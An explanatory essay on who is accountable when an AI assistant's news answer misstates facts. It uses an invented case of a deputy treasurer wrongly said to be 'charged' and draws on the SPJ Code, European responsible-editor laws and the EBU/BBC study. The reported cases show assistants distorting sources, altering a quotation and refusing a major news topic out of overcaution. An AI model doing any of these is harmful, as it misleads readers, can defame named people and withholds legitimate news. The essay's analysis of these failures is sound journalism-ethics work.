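# Who is the accountable editor for an AI assistant's news answer

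## What an accountable editor does, and what an AI news answer lacks

Editorial accountability means that people who publish news answer for it by putting their names to their work, taking complaints and correcting errors. Newspapers and broadcasters built this practice over more than a century, through professional codes, house rules and, in some countries, statute. Many people now also get news from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions in sentences generated by a computer model. A news answer is an assistant's reply to a question about current events. When a news answer is wrong, people disagree about who should be held accountable. Some say the developer, the company that builds the assistant and offers it to the public. Others say the cited news organisation or the reader who believed the reply. It is quite possible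 that in practice nobody is held accountable.

In an invented case, police in a small town question the deputy treasurer about money missing from the council's accounts, then let her go home. That evening, the local paper reports that police have questioned her and have charged nobody. The next morning, a resident asks an AI assistant what is happening with the council's money. The assistant's answer includes the sentence "Police have charged the deputy treasurer over the missing funds," with a link to the paper's story.

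Being questioned is much less serious than being charged. Police question witnesses as well as suspects, and often nothing follows, while a charge is a formal accusation that opens a criminal case. A report that she was charged could get the official suspended from her job, and a landlord who looks her up is unlikely to ring the police to check.

### How the answer came about

The resident's question first goes to the product's software, which determines whether the model can answer from what it learned in training or needs to look something up. Training ended well before this week's news, so the software (often the model itself) turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages. The index returns a ranked list. The software fetches the text of a few pages near the top, or sometimes only short extracts, and gives the model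 the passages that seem relevant, along with the question and some standing instructions from the product's operator. This fetching is called retrieval.

The language model then generates the answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, given the question, the instructions, the passages and the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely candidates. This procedure doesn't copy a sentence from the paper, and it doesn't compare the finished sentence with the paper unless the operator has added a separate check. So the software can pick "charged" just because, in the text used to train the model, stories about police, an official and missing money often go on to a charge.

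The link comes last. In some products the model generates a source marker along with the sentence; in others a second program links each finished sentence to the passage that matches it most closely. Either way, the link is good evidence that the paper's story was among the materials, but much weaker evidence that the story supports the sentence. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation.

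The wrong word could also have come from somewhere else, and an outsider couldn't tell where. The index might hold an article about a treasurer two counties away whom police did charge. The software might have fetched a botched rewrite of the paper's story from another website. Or the resident might have typed "why did they charge the treasurer?" and supplied the word himself.

The chain has five parties. The news organisation reported the facts, correctly in this case. The operator of the search index decided which pages to store and how to rank them. The model developer trained the model, which influenced how it handles a passage about a police interview. The operator of the product wrote the instructions, decided how many pages to fetch, designed the small link and put its brand at the top of the screen. The reader asked the question and decided whether to believe the reply.

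One company may fill several of these places. With AI Overviews, Google runs the index, the model and the product. Microsoft's Copilot uses the company's own index, Bing, but has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Perplexity has long offered other companies' models in its product. The more companies in the middle of the chain, the more easily each can send the official to another.

She also has no published edition to point to. The paper printed the same text for everybody, so she can show anyone the line, but the assistant generated its reply for a single resident. The software picks among likely words partly at random, and the index changes from hour to hour, so the next person to ask might get "questioned", or "arrested", or no mention of her at all. She may never learn that the sentence existed unless the resident shows her a screenshot, and any record the operator kept is in logs she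 can't see.

### The duties in the SPJ Code

If the paper had made the mistake, the best-known American guide to what she could expect from it would be the Code of Ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). Its four principles are "Seek Truth and Report It", "Minimize Harm", "Act Independently" and "Be Accountable and Transparent". The last one matters most here. The 2014 revision added transparency to it, as SPJ's *Ethics Code Revision Project* explained at the time.

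In its 2014 text, SPJ describes the principle as taking responsibility for one's work and explaining one's decisions to the public, and lists five duties under it.

Journalists should, first, explain their ethical choices and processes to audiences and encourage a civil dialogue about their coverage. In the official's case, the paper got its facts right, but an editor still had a choice to explain, which was whether to name her. Elsewhere in the Code, SPJ tells journalists to consider the consequences of identifying a suspect before she faces legal charges. Stephen Adler, who served on the committee that revised the Code in 2026, discusses this passage in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age*. He asks how a reporter can reconcile the presumption of innocence with the newsworthiness of an accusation, and he wanted the new text to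 address the question directly. An editor who named the deputy treasurer may have had a good reason, for example that she handles public money, and the duty to explain means he owes her and the readers that reason.

The second duty is to respond quickly to questions about accuracy, clarity and fairness, which covers more than factual errors. "Police questioned the deputy treasurer" is accurate, but if the story left out that officers also questioned eleven of her colleagues that day, she has a fair complaint and the paper should deal with it.

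When most people talk about accountability, they mean the duty to correct mistakes. Journalists should acknowledge their errors, correct them promptly and prominently, and explain the correction carefully and clearly. A silent change to the website might be prompt, but it would meet none of the other requirements, and people who read "charged" on Tuesday evening would go on believing it.

The fourth duty is to expose unethical conduct in journalism, including inside one's own organisation, and the fifth is to abide by the same high standards journalists expect of others. These duties help the official less directly, by giving rival outlets and a newspaper's own staff a professional reason to write about the newspaper when it smears people and won't correct the story.

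Two other lines in the Code, both under "Seek Truth and Report It", apply closely to AI news answers. SPJ tells journalists to take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify a story when they summarise it, and to update and correct information throughout the life of a story. A news answer is a summary, and an assistant may keep producing it for as long as people ask.

Regardless of which of these duties a model could carry out, the principle assumes that somebody made a decision that can be explained. In the example, the editor decided to name the official, but nobody decided to say that police had charged her. The model generated that statement after people at several companies had made general decisions about training, ranking and instructions weeks or months earlier.

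### The 2026 revision

SPJ adopted its first code in 1926 and has revised it six times. The most recent revision took about a year, and SPJ considered AI from the start. The ethics committee published its draft on 10 August 2026. According to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the national board endorsed the changes on 25 September, and 93% of the members who voted approved them during SPJ's convention in early October.

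The committee surveyed 361 journalists and 367 news consumers, according to Trusting News' *Listen to what the public says about journalism ethics*, which reports broad agreement from the public on accuracy, transparency and accountability. Almost 70% of the consumers said they had come across journalism in the past year that they considered unethical or misleading. The samples weren't nationally representative, so these figures are best read as the views of people who care enough about journalism ethics to fill in a survey about it.

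The draft ethics code never mentions AI by name. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) explains that the committee avoided the term so as not to date the document, much as its predecessors had avoided mentioning social media. The drafters instead wrote that speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness, and added, "Journalists are ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used." *Journalism's ethics code gets an AI-era rewrite as trust in media craters*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the same sentence with a word or two different. Chris Roberts, the committee's vice chair, explained in that report that he didn't want people "using the excuse of a technology" for work that fell short.

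That sentence may not appear word for word in the Code that members approved. Dan Axelrod, who chaired the committee, had told CJR to expect some changes before the convention. SPJ Colorado lists AI and machine-generated content among the subjects of the approved revision but doesn't quote the line, so the wording is confirmed only in the August draft. The idea behind it probably survived. When SPJ updated the online notes to the 2014 text, Roberts had already argued that the Code matters whatever technologies journalists use to gather and distribute information.

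If the idea did survive, it would settle only one version of the official's case. If the local reporter had asked an assistant to tidy up her story, and the assistant had changed "questioned" to "charged", the reporter would be responsible. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who directs a computational journalism lab at Northwestern University and advised the committee on AI, told CJR roughly the same thing. Some journalists may be comfortable having a tool draft an article from their material, he said, and they have to be responsible for the result. But the resident in the example went straight to the assistant. No journalist handled the words after the paper's own story, so the sentence about tools applies to nobody in that case.

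The Code is voluntary, so the developer could decline to follow it, just as a newspaper could. SPJ Colorado adds that the Code doesn't establish who qualifies as a journalist and doesn't function as a set of enforceable rules. The 2014 text goes further, stating that the Code could not be legally enforceable under the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Still, its preamble encourages "all people in all media" to use the principles in the practice of journalism, and Chris Vaccaro, who was SPJ's president during the revision, told CJR that the Code could apply to everybody creating content.

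The public doesn't have a settled idea of who counts as a journalist either. The Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* (2026) reports that 46% of American adults say their news comes mostly from people they consider journalists, 8% say it comes mostly from people they don't, and 32% describe a roughly even split.

Adler defends an unenforceable code as something for journalists to consult and for newsrooms to adopt or adapt, as many hundreds of them have. This seems right, and it implies that the code becomes binding when a newsroom adopts it. A paper that writes the Code into its staff handbook can discipline a reporter who ignores it. An editor's promise to run the newsroom by the Code therefore helps the official much more than a copy on the wall does.

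### Who does what for a wronged reader

If the paper itself had printed "charged", several people would help correct the error, each doing something different for her.

She learns from the byline who wrote the story, so she knows whom to ring. The reporter still has a notebook, remembers what the police spokesman said and can often see within a minute how the error happened. The byline also puts the reporter's reputation at stake from the start, which probably prevents more errors than it helps correct.

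The editor controls the text. He could have held the story for a second call to the police station, and he can now order a correction without anyone's permission. The same person or body needs both powers, because it is unfair to blame someone for a sentence he had no chance to stop, and useless to complain to someone who can't change it. For AI assistants too, an accountable editor is an identifiable person or body that decides what goes out, answers complaints about it and orders corrections.

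Larger organisations also have a standards desk, whose staff set and enforce rules on accuracy, sourcing and corrections. They might, for example, require a court document or a named prosecutor before anyone writes "charged". The official will probably never speak to them, but she is treated consistently because the rule existed before her case and would have applied equally to the mayor.

If the editor dismisses her complaint, she might turn to an ombudsman, usually called a public editor at American outlets, who handles complaints independently of the newsroom. An ombudsman usually can't order a correction, but he can put her questions to the reporter and the editor and publish what he finds under the organisation's own name, which is embarrassing enough to have some effect.

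Editors publish corrections for readers they will never meet, in a corrections column or, these days, in a note at the foot of an online article. Some readers who saw the first version will see the correction, and anyone who looks up the story next year will find it there. Trusting News, a project that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, advises them to admit the mistake, explain how it happened, say what they are doing to prevent another, and make it easy to find out how to request a correction. It also suggests publishing their corrections policy.

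The official could count on less of this than it might seem, because news organisations have been cutting ombudsmen for years. The Washington Post gave up its ombudsman in 2013, and The New York Times closed its public editor's office in 2017, fourteen years after setting it up in response to Jayson Blair's fabricated stories. The Times's publisher argued then that readers on social media had become a watchdog in their own right. That is partly true, but those readers cannot see the reporter's notes.

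A few news organizations still have a public editor. Kelly McBride has held the post at NPR, the American public radio network, since 2020, and according to Indiana Public Media's *2026 Poynter Lecture* (2026) she has taken up accusations of liberal bias and worries about a correspondent's friendships with Supreme Court justices. ISOJ's *How to Rebuild Trust in Journalism* (2025), the transcript of a conference panel, lists Stephen Buckley as public editor of The Dallas Morning News. A small-town paper probably never had an ombudsman or a standards desk, and the official would be dealing with one harassed editor who does everything. So the fair comparison for an AI assistant is that editor, not a fully staffed newsroom of the 1990s.

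### Countries where an editor must answer by law

In the United States, a paper names an editor because it chooses to. Some European countries leave less to choice.

Sweden has the purest version of the accountable editor. Under its Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, the owner of a periodical must appoint a responsible editor (*ansvarig utgivare*) and print that person's name in every issue. The editor decides what goes in, and nothing may appear against their will. In return, the editor alone carries the criminal liability for unlawful content such as defamation. This holds whoever wrote the article, and even if the editor never read it, because the law presumes that they knew what was in the paper. The reporter generally isn't liable. If there is no valid responsible editor, liability moves to the owner, then to the printer and finally to the distributor, so that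 a wronged person always has someone to hold responsible. A second constitutional law extends the same scheme to broadcasting and to many news websites.

Germany leaves press law to its states, whose press acts are broadly alike. A newspaper must carry an imprint (*Impressum*) with the name and address of its responsible editor, or of several if they divide the sections between them. Typically the editor must live within reach of the courts, have full legal capacity and be subject to criminal prosecution without restriction. The last condition has a history going back to the nineteenth century, when German papers that expected trouble with the censors appointed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose main duty was to sit in prison while the real editors kept working. Naming an editor means little if that person has no say over the text, and the same would be true if a company put a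 name beside its AI assistant's answers.

German law also gives the official a right of reply that she doesn't have in America. If a paper makes a factual claim about her, she can demand that it print her own version (a *Gegendarstellung*), generally without first proving the paper wrong. The responsible editor and the publisher are both obliged to print it. A treaty between the German states applies similar rules on naming a responsible editor and publishing replies to online services with journalistic and editorial content.

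Norway's Media Liability Act of 2020 likewise requires editor-run news media to have a responsible editor, and it protects that editor from the owner. The owner may hire and fire the editor, but may not instruct or overrule the editor on editorial questions. Without this independence, the editor could be held liable for an article the owner dictated.

All of these schemes assume that one person could, at least in principle, read an item and stop it before anyone else saw it. A busy Swedish editor won't read every line before publication, but he could. An AI assistant generates a news answer only when someone asks for it, and that person is its first reader. The Swedish system pairs liability with control over each text in advance. Someone at the developer could certainly accept liability for the answers, but the control would have to take a different form, perhaps control over which subjects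 the assistant handles and what it may generate about named people.

### What the official finds at the assistant

She has her screenshot and wants to put the matter right. This is roughly what she can expect today from the paper and from a typical assistant for each of the same functions.

| What she looks for | At the local paper | At an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who wrote the sentence | The reporter, by name | A product name |
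| Somebody who could have stopped it | The editor | Nobody who saw this answer in advance; staff who set the general instructions and filters |
| Rules on words such as "charged" | House rules, or a standards desk at a large organisation | At some developers, a behaviour specification, meaning a written statement of how the model should behave |
| An independent hearing | An ombudsman, at very few papers | Ordinarily nobody inside the company |
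| A way to complain | The editor's telephone number | A feedback button, and forms for legal or privacy requests |
| A correction that reaches the same readers | A printed correction, or a note on the article | Ordinarily none; at best, different answers from then on |
| A person who answers in law for the text | In Germany, Sweden and Norway, the responsible editor | No name beside the answer |

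The bottom half of the right-hand column is more serious for her. A developer could block the false sentence tomorrow, but the resident who read it on Wednesday morning would still think police had charged her, because nobody goes back to tell him it was false.

The assistant does reliably give her a link to the local paper, which has a named reporter and an editor she can phone. The editor can confirm that the story has said "questioned" since Tuesday evening and offer his sympathy, but he has nothing to correct. If he wants the assistant's sentence changed, he has to fill in the same form that she does.

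## The case that the developer is the editor

News organisations mostly complain about particular things AI companies do, such as mangling a quotation or leaving out a link. Together, these complaints amount to a case that the developer already does an editor's job. The case depends on people's powers rather than their job titles. The local paper's editor chose to run the story about the deputy treasurer, approved its wording and could have changed it the next day. The developer that operates the assistant has the same powers over the news answer, even if another company made the model.

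### Selection, wording and control

The resident who asked about the council's money didn't say which articles to use, so the assistant's software picked them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC documented cases where this went badly in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant problems in 45% of them. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to say that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a Radio France comedy segment as fact. The journalists had some influence over the choice of outlet, because they had asked for their own broadcasters' material where possible, but they hadn't asked for comedy or for news almost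 twenty years old.

Leaving a story out is also a choice. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a small-town doctor faced accusations of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits. NRK considered the case one of the biggest stories in Norway in the past year or more, and the evaluators suspected that a safety filter had blocked the question because it involved abuse. If a newspaper had ignored the case, its readers would at least have known whom to ask for an explanation.

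The wording is the assistant's own even when the source is good. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent more than 38 years in prison when a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still in progress. The journalist who assessed the answer called it materially unfair to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. Much as when an assistant turns "questioned" into "charged", the cited outlet had the facts right and the assistant introduced the unfair part. Perplexity went further in an answer about a bin strike in Birmingham. It changed a union leader's words, which the BBC had quoted as "savage pay cuts", to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

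A traditional search engine also selects and ranks, but it then sends the reader to someone else's article, whereas a news answer is complete enough that many readers stop there. An evaluator at the Swedish broadcaster SVT noticed that all four assistants let readers check sources but didn't encourage it, and thought that in product design this amounts to discouraging it. Checking is also hard work, and according to the EBU and BBC, journalists could need several hours to work through a single response. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) in *Q&A with Peter Archer* that third parties are now using AI to create content, including summaries of the news. On this view, creating that content puts them in the news business.

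When an answer is wrong, only the developer can change the system that generated it. Some of that system's settings, such as when it declines to answer, would count as editorial policy at a newspaper. The assistants in the study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU and BBC cite, have argued that language models guess because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that better scoring could change this. When the developer sets how readily the model declines to answer, it makes a decision similar to an editor's about whether a story is solid enough to print, but for all stories at once.

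Nobody at the developer read the sentence about the deputy treasurer before the resident did. But Swedish editors also answer for text they haven't read, and the developer chose to offer answers about crime and named people without anyone reading them first. This seems a good argument for holding the developer accountable for wording and correction. It is weaker for selection, because the resident's question and, in some products, another company's search index also affect which articles the model receives.

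### Demands that the developer answer for the text

News organisations have made three kinds of request to developers. They want the news to be accurate and its sources visible, they want developers to ask permission and pay to use their content, and occasionally they want a developer to take responsibility for a text as its own.

The clearest demand for a company to answer for a text came from the Guardian in 2023, before most people had seen an AI news answer. Microsoft Start, a news aggregator, had carried a Guardian article about a woman found dead at a school in Australia. Next to it, Microsoft ran an AI-generated poll that asked readers what they thought had caused her death (Axios, *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback*, 2023). The poll was labelled "Insights from AI" (The Verge, *Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report*, 2023),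 but readers still blamed the Guardian. One comment that Neowin collected called for the reporter to be sacked.

Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, arguing that Microsoft should add a note to the poll taking "full responsibility" for it. She also wanted an assurance that Microsoft would not use experimental technology on or beside Guardian journalism without explicit approval, and would always tell users when generative AI had produced extras like the poll. A poll isn't a news answer, but the Guardian was in the same position as the local paper is now. A company's software had generated text beside the Guardian's name, and readers held the Guardian responsible.

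Microsoft switched off its generated polls on all news articles, said it was investigating, and conceded that a poll should not have appeared alongside an article of that nature. In the statement The Verge printed, Microsoft did not offer the note or promise to ask first next time. Its response still supports the argument from control, because Microsoft could withdraw the feature from every news article within about a day, while the Guardian had no power to remove it from any of them.

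The EBU and BBC have come closest to a general demand of this kind. In the foreword to their 2025 study, Archer and Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director-general, write that AI developers "must be held to account for the quality and impact of their products". They would prefer the industry to solve the problem itself but want policymakers and regulators to look at it urgently. The report's conclusion goes a little further. It concedes that all media organisations make occasional errors but says they have processes to identify, acknowledge and correct them, and that "the same accountability" should exist for AI assistants.

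This would mean a great deal to the deputy treasurer if anyone spelled it out, but the EBU and BBC don't say who would take her complaint, how soon a correction should follow or whether anyone would tell the resident. They do ask developers to publish their error results regularly, by language and market. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters also call on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism, and call for continuing independent monitoring. These measures would hold a company to account for its average error rate. Lowering that rate would make errors about other officials less likely, but it wouldn't correct the sentence about the deputy treasurer.

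Reuters asked the four companies for comment but had to rely on older statements, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Google had said that it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were trying to reduce hallucinations, which are details a model makes up. Companies make similar statements about product faults, and none of the four accepted or rejected an editor's duties.

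### Demands for accuracy and visible sources

Most of the collective campaigning has asked for less than that. On 5 May 2025, at a congress in Kraków, the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, published five principles for AI companies. Broadcasting associations from North America, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific endorsed them, as did FIPP, an association of magazine and other media owners. Under the principles, set out in the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), developers should use news content only with the originator's authorisation and should fairly recognise its value. The original source behind AI-generated material must be "apparent and accessible to citizens". The EBU and WAN-IFRA also tell developers that drawing on a plurality of news media will benefit their tools, and invite them to a formal dialogue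 on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

The principle about sources opens with the words "Accuracy and attribution matter", but it requires only attribution. The assistant's answer about the deputy treasurer would comply because it links to the local paper, even though the sentence above the link is false.

Later that year Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, and Vincent Peyrègne, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, restated the principles in the Daily Maverick as "five clear requirements". They used harsher language, now calling unsanctioned scraping (the automated copying of web pages) theft. They also improved the transparency requirement, writing that people are entitled to know where information came from "and if it differs from the original", which would cover the "charged" example. Corbin and Peyrègne accused technology companies of falling far short of their "responsibility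 to truth", but the five requirements don't specify what a company owes somebody when it falls short.

After the October study, the EBU, WAN-IFRA and FIPP took the principles into a campaign called Facts In: Facts Out. According to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, the campaign calls for AI systems to stop distorting news content and for the source behind any AI-generated content to be visible and verifiable. Peyrègne described it as "not about blame" and as an invitation to collaborate. That may well be good tactics, but it means the campaign hasn't asked for an accountable editor, because taking the blame is a large part of that role.

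The broadcasters have also offered practical help. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a good answer to a news question and sorts bad ones by type, including fabricated facts, misrepresented sources, outdated information and muddled chronology. It resembles the rules a standards desk might write, but the broadcasters have no power over the developers it is meant for. The EBU was talking to large technology companies by October 2025, yet the foreword to the study repeated the invitation to a formal dialogue, which suggests that the formal dialogue hadn't started.

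### Demands for consent and payment

The BBC wrote to Perplexity in much sharper terms in June 2025, accusing it of training its "default AI model" on BBC content, according to the Financial Times report that The Sun Malaysia summarises. It threatened to seek an injunction unless Perplexity stopped scraping, deleted its copies and proposed financial compensation. The BBC raised accuracy as a supporting point, citing its own earlier research and arguing that some of Perplexity's answers fell short of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines and damaged its reputation with audiences, BBC News reported. The BBC therefore applied editorial standards to Perplexity but sought the remedies of a copyright owner. None of the reported demands was for a correction, although the BBC had complained to Apple about false news summaries six months earlier.

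Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic" and accused the BBC of misunderstanding technology and the internet, according to Neowin's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action over content scraping*. Hersey (2025) reports in *Perplexity AI, BBC spat pits copyright against Google monopoly accusations* that Perplexity also said the BBC was trying to "preserve Google's illegal monopoly", without explaining to the BBC what Google had to do with it. Perplexity denied using BBC content to develop its AI systems, according to heise online's *Content scraping*. The reported replies don't address the complaint about accuracy.

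Publishers spoke out more in 2026, mostly about permission and money. In June A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, told them that their profession had been "too quiet" in the face of abuses by AI companies, as quoted in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*. By mid-October a new coalition, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*.

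SPUR wrote to Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity and Google about robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may fetch. It asked whether and by when their assistants would respect publishers' blocks, or why they would not. The companies had already stated in their technical documentation that an assistant may bypass the file because a human user triggered the request, according to Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*. Anthropic, which didn't get the letter, states that the bot its Claude assistant uses to fetch pages obeys the file.

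The companies' reasoning is about access, but it also bears on who the editor is. If the user fetched the page, then the user chose the source and the company only carried out the request. This is plausible when someone pastes in an address and asks for a summary, but not when a resident asks what is happening with the council's money and doesn't know which pages the software will open.

A separate coalition of European and Canadian publishers has called for fair payment and for tools to authorise, monitor and enforce the use of their content. According to iDNES.cz's *Koalice vydavatelů chce chránit žurnalistiku*, the coalition recommends basing accountability mechanisms on SPUR's standard for recording how AI systems use articles. "Accountability" here means that a developer can show a publisher what it took. In Britain, news executives and editors asked the prime minister in October 2026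 to back an AI transparency bill (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*).

Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of The New York Times, came closer to the subject of editing that September. She said AI companies "have to pay us" under a contract, and she also wanted permission and control over use. TheWrap's *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* also quotes her as saying that technology companies have "enormous responsibility for the quality of information" because they control so much of how people find it, but she named no particular duty that came with that responsibility.

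| Demand | Accuracy and attribution | Consent and payment | Editorial responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian to Microsoft, 2023 | Label AI-generated extras | Prior approval; talks on payment | A note taking "full responsibility" for the poll |
| EBU and WAN-IFRA principles, 2025, and Facts In: Facts Out | Visible original source | Authorisation; fair recognition of value | None |
| BBC to Perplexity, 2025 | A complaint about quality, without a request for correction | Stop scraping, delete copies, pay | None |
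| EBU and BBC study, 2025 | Fewer errors; published results | More control for publishers | "The same accountability" as the media, without details |
| SPUR to five companies, 2026 | None | Respect for publishers' blocks | None |
| European and Canadian publishers, 2026 | Transparency about use | Authorisation, monitoring, fair payment | None |
| New York Times chief executive, 2026 | None | Permission, control and payment | "Enormous responsibility", without a stated duty |

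Only the Guardian explicitly asked a company to take public responsibility for a specific text, and even Bateson's wording was mild. According to Neowin, she saw a "strong case" for the note. Nobody in the table asked for a named editor at a developer or for a corrections page. News organisations have therefore asked for much less than the argument that developers do an editor's work would support.

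### The objection that publishers want money

A sceptic will notice that news organisations often raise truth and money in the same statement. Barbara Massing, director general of the German broadcaster DW, responded to the EBU study with a warning about democracy and, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, also called for regulation and a fair share of the returns for creators. Bateson used her letter about the poll to complain that Microsoft hadn't responded substantively on paying publishers for AI training. The trade press also links the two, as in Ponsford (2025), *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. A developer might reasonably conclude that talk of responsibility is a bargaining position and would end if publishers were paid enough.

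The motive can't settle the question, because whether a developer does an editor's work doesn't depend on who points it out or why. But the sceptic is right that the claims are separate, as the Guardian's own case shows. Microsoft had a licence to run Guardian content, as MediaPost reports, and the poll still appeared. Licensing every newspaper in the country wouldn't prevent a developer's model from choosing the word "charged".

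Publishers' better defence of the bundle is that permission gives them leverage. Bateson wrote that copyright lets publishers negotiate the terms on which others use their journalism, and those terms could include accuracy. An outlet can threaten to withdraw its articles, which gives it more leverage than a feedback button does. But that leverage belongs to the outlet. The deputy treasurer isn't a party to the contract, and if the assistant smears her without mentioning the outlet, the outlet has little reason to use up goodwill on her behalf.

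Consent and accuracy can even conflict. If the local paper blocks the assistant, the software may find only the botched rewrite on another website and do worse than before. Archer would answer that access does not ensure accuracy, since the BBC let the assistants in for its research and they distorted its content anyway. Both points seem true, and they are a reason to argue for an editor's duties separately from the licensing dispute, without waiting for it to end.

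### The objection that editors are free to choose

Calling the developer an editor might also give it more freedom than it takes away, because editors have rights as well as duties, mainly the right to decide what to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them, partly because the law intruded on the function of editors. A developer with the same standing could drop the Frosta case or favour one party's newspapers, and defend the choice as editorial judgement. Such choices would be harder to check than a newspaper's, because readers can buy another paper and compare front pages but have nothing to compare with a private answer on a phone.

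News organisations haven't quite faced a conflict in what they are asking for. The EBU and BBC want developers to answer for errors as editors do, but also to take instructions on which sources to use, which an editor would refuse. They want regulators to consider, among other things, the prominence of trusted public service content in AI assistants. That is a sensible thing to ask of a cable network or a television menu, but nobody would ask a regulator to make The Sun put BBC reports on its front page.

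The developer already has the power to choose, and refusing it the title of editor won't take that power away. The title might bring legal protection, but the law can impose an editor's duties without granting a newspaper's full freedom. British broadcasters choose their own stories but must report news with due accuracy and due impartiality or face the regulator, Ofcom. A similar arrangement for AI assistants is easy to imagine in Europe but much harder in the United States, where *Tornillo* protects newspapers and developers would surely claim the same protection.

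The view is easier to defend if it covers only the sentences an assistant generates about people. The developer could be accountable for those sentences, and for correcting them, while the argument over which sources the assistant should favour continues separately. The deputy treasurer wants the developer to stop the assistant repeating "charged" and to tell the resident that it was wrong, and she doesn't care whether public broadcasters appear near the top of the answer.

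## The case that the developer is an intermediary and the reader must check

If the deputy treasurer asked the developer who was responsible for the word "charged", its lawyers would probably say that the company runs a tool for finding and summarising other people's reporting, that it had warned the resident about mistakes, and that he could have opened the link. They probably wouldn't name an editor. In legal terms, they would be describing the company as an intermediary, which passes on other people's statements and is usually liable for them only after a complaint, or not at all.

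She may hear that as an excuse, and the companies do have a financial interest in it. There are still good reasons to hesitate before giving a developer a newspaper editor's duties.

### Reasons to treat the developer as an intermediary

When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a reporter has written it and an editor has usually read it, but nobody at the developer has written or read what an AI assistant tells a user. Jess Miers, a lawyer who then worked for Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that technology companies fund, argued for protecting developers in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Section 230 is the American law that shields websites from most liability for what other people post. She likened ChatGPT to a search engine or autocomplete, because its output depends on what the user types and on text that other people wrote. In *Authorbots*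 (2023), the law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu concluded that Section 230 would probably cover services built on ChatGPT in many cases, and that this would generally be good. They also thought that users of those services might face more legal risk than people commonly believe.

Google compares its AI Overviews to search. After they made some famous mistakes just after their American launch in May 2024, the company said that they "work very differently than chatbots" because the model is tied to Google's web ranking and carries out traditional search tasks, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews’ viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy*. Google's own post, *AI Overviews*, described people using the overviews as a "jumping off point" to visit web pages. On this account, an overview is a longer version of the two-line snippets that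 search engines have always shown under links, and few people would call a search engine the editor of those snippets.

ChatGPT also gives too many answers for people to check each one first. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If one in a hundred concerned the news, and a checker could approve one answer a minute for eight hours, OpenAI would need about 52,000 checkers every day. One answer a minute is optimistic, since the journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed several hours for one answer. Even with enough checkers, no developer could hold each answer for someone to read, as an editor can with a story, and still have a product that replies in seconds.

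The links matter too. Angélique Roy, a Canadian health sciences librarian quoted on UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, says Perplexity's in-text citations allow users to verify information. In the deputy treasurer's case, the link leads to the local paper, whose editor can phone the police station. The developer's staff have never been to the town. If the paper had wrongly printed "charged", it would be much better for the paper to correct its story and the assistant to pick up the correction than for a company in California to try to work out what the police had done.

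The most serious worry is that a developer liable for every false sentence would have its assistant refuse questions about living people, starting with those who can afford lawyers. The public has good reason to ask about many of these people. A newspaper accepts some risk of libel because it sells news, but a developer earns almost nothing from a question about a small town's council. A single lawsuit could cost the developer hundreds of thousands of dollars, so refusing is cheaper.

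In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write one of a handful of names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false answer, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged another name, David Mayer. Such a filter also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name, and voters could hardly use ChatGPT to ask about Hood's record.

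Small outlets could suffer in a similar way. A developer that had to pay for errors would prefer sources that have a legal department and agree by contract to cover the developer's losses. The local paper, which has one overworked editor, could probably offer neither. The assistant might then leave the paper out, and the resident would learn nothing about the council's money.

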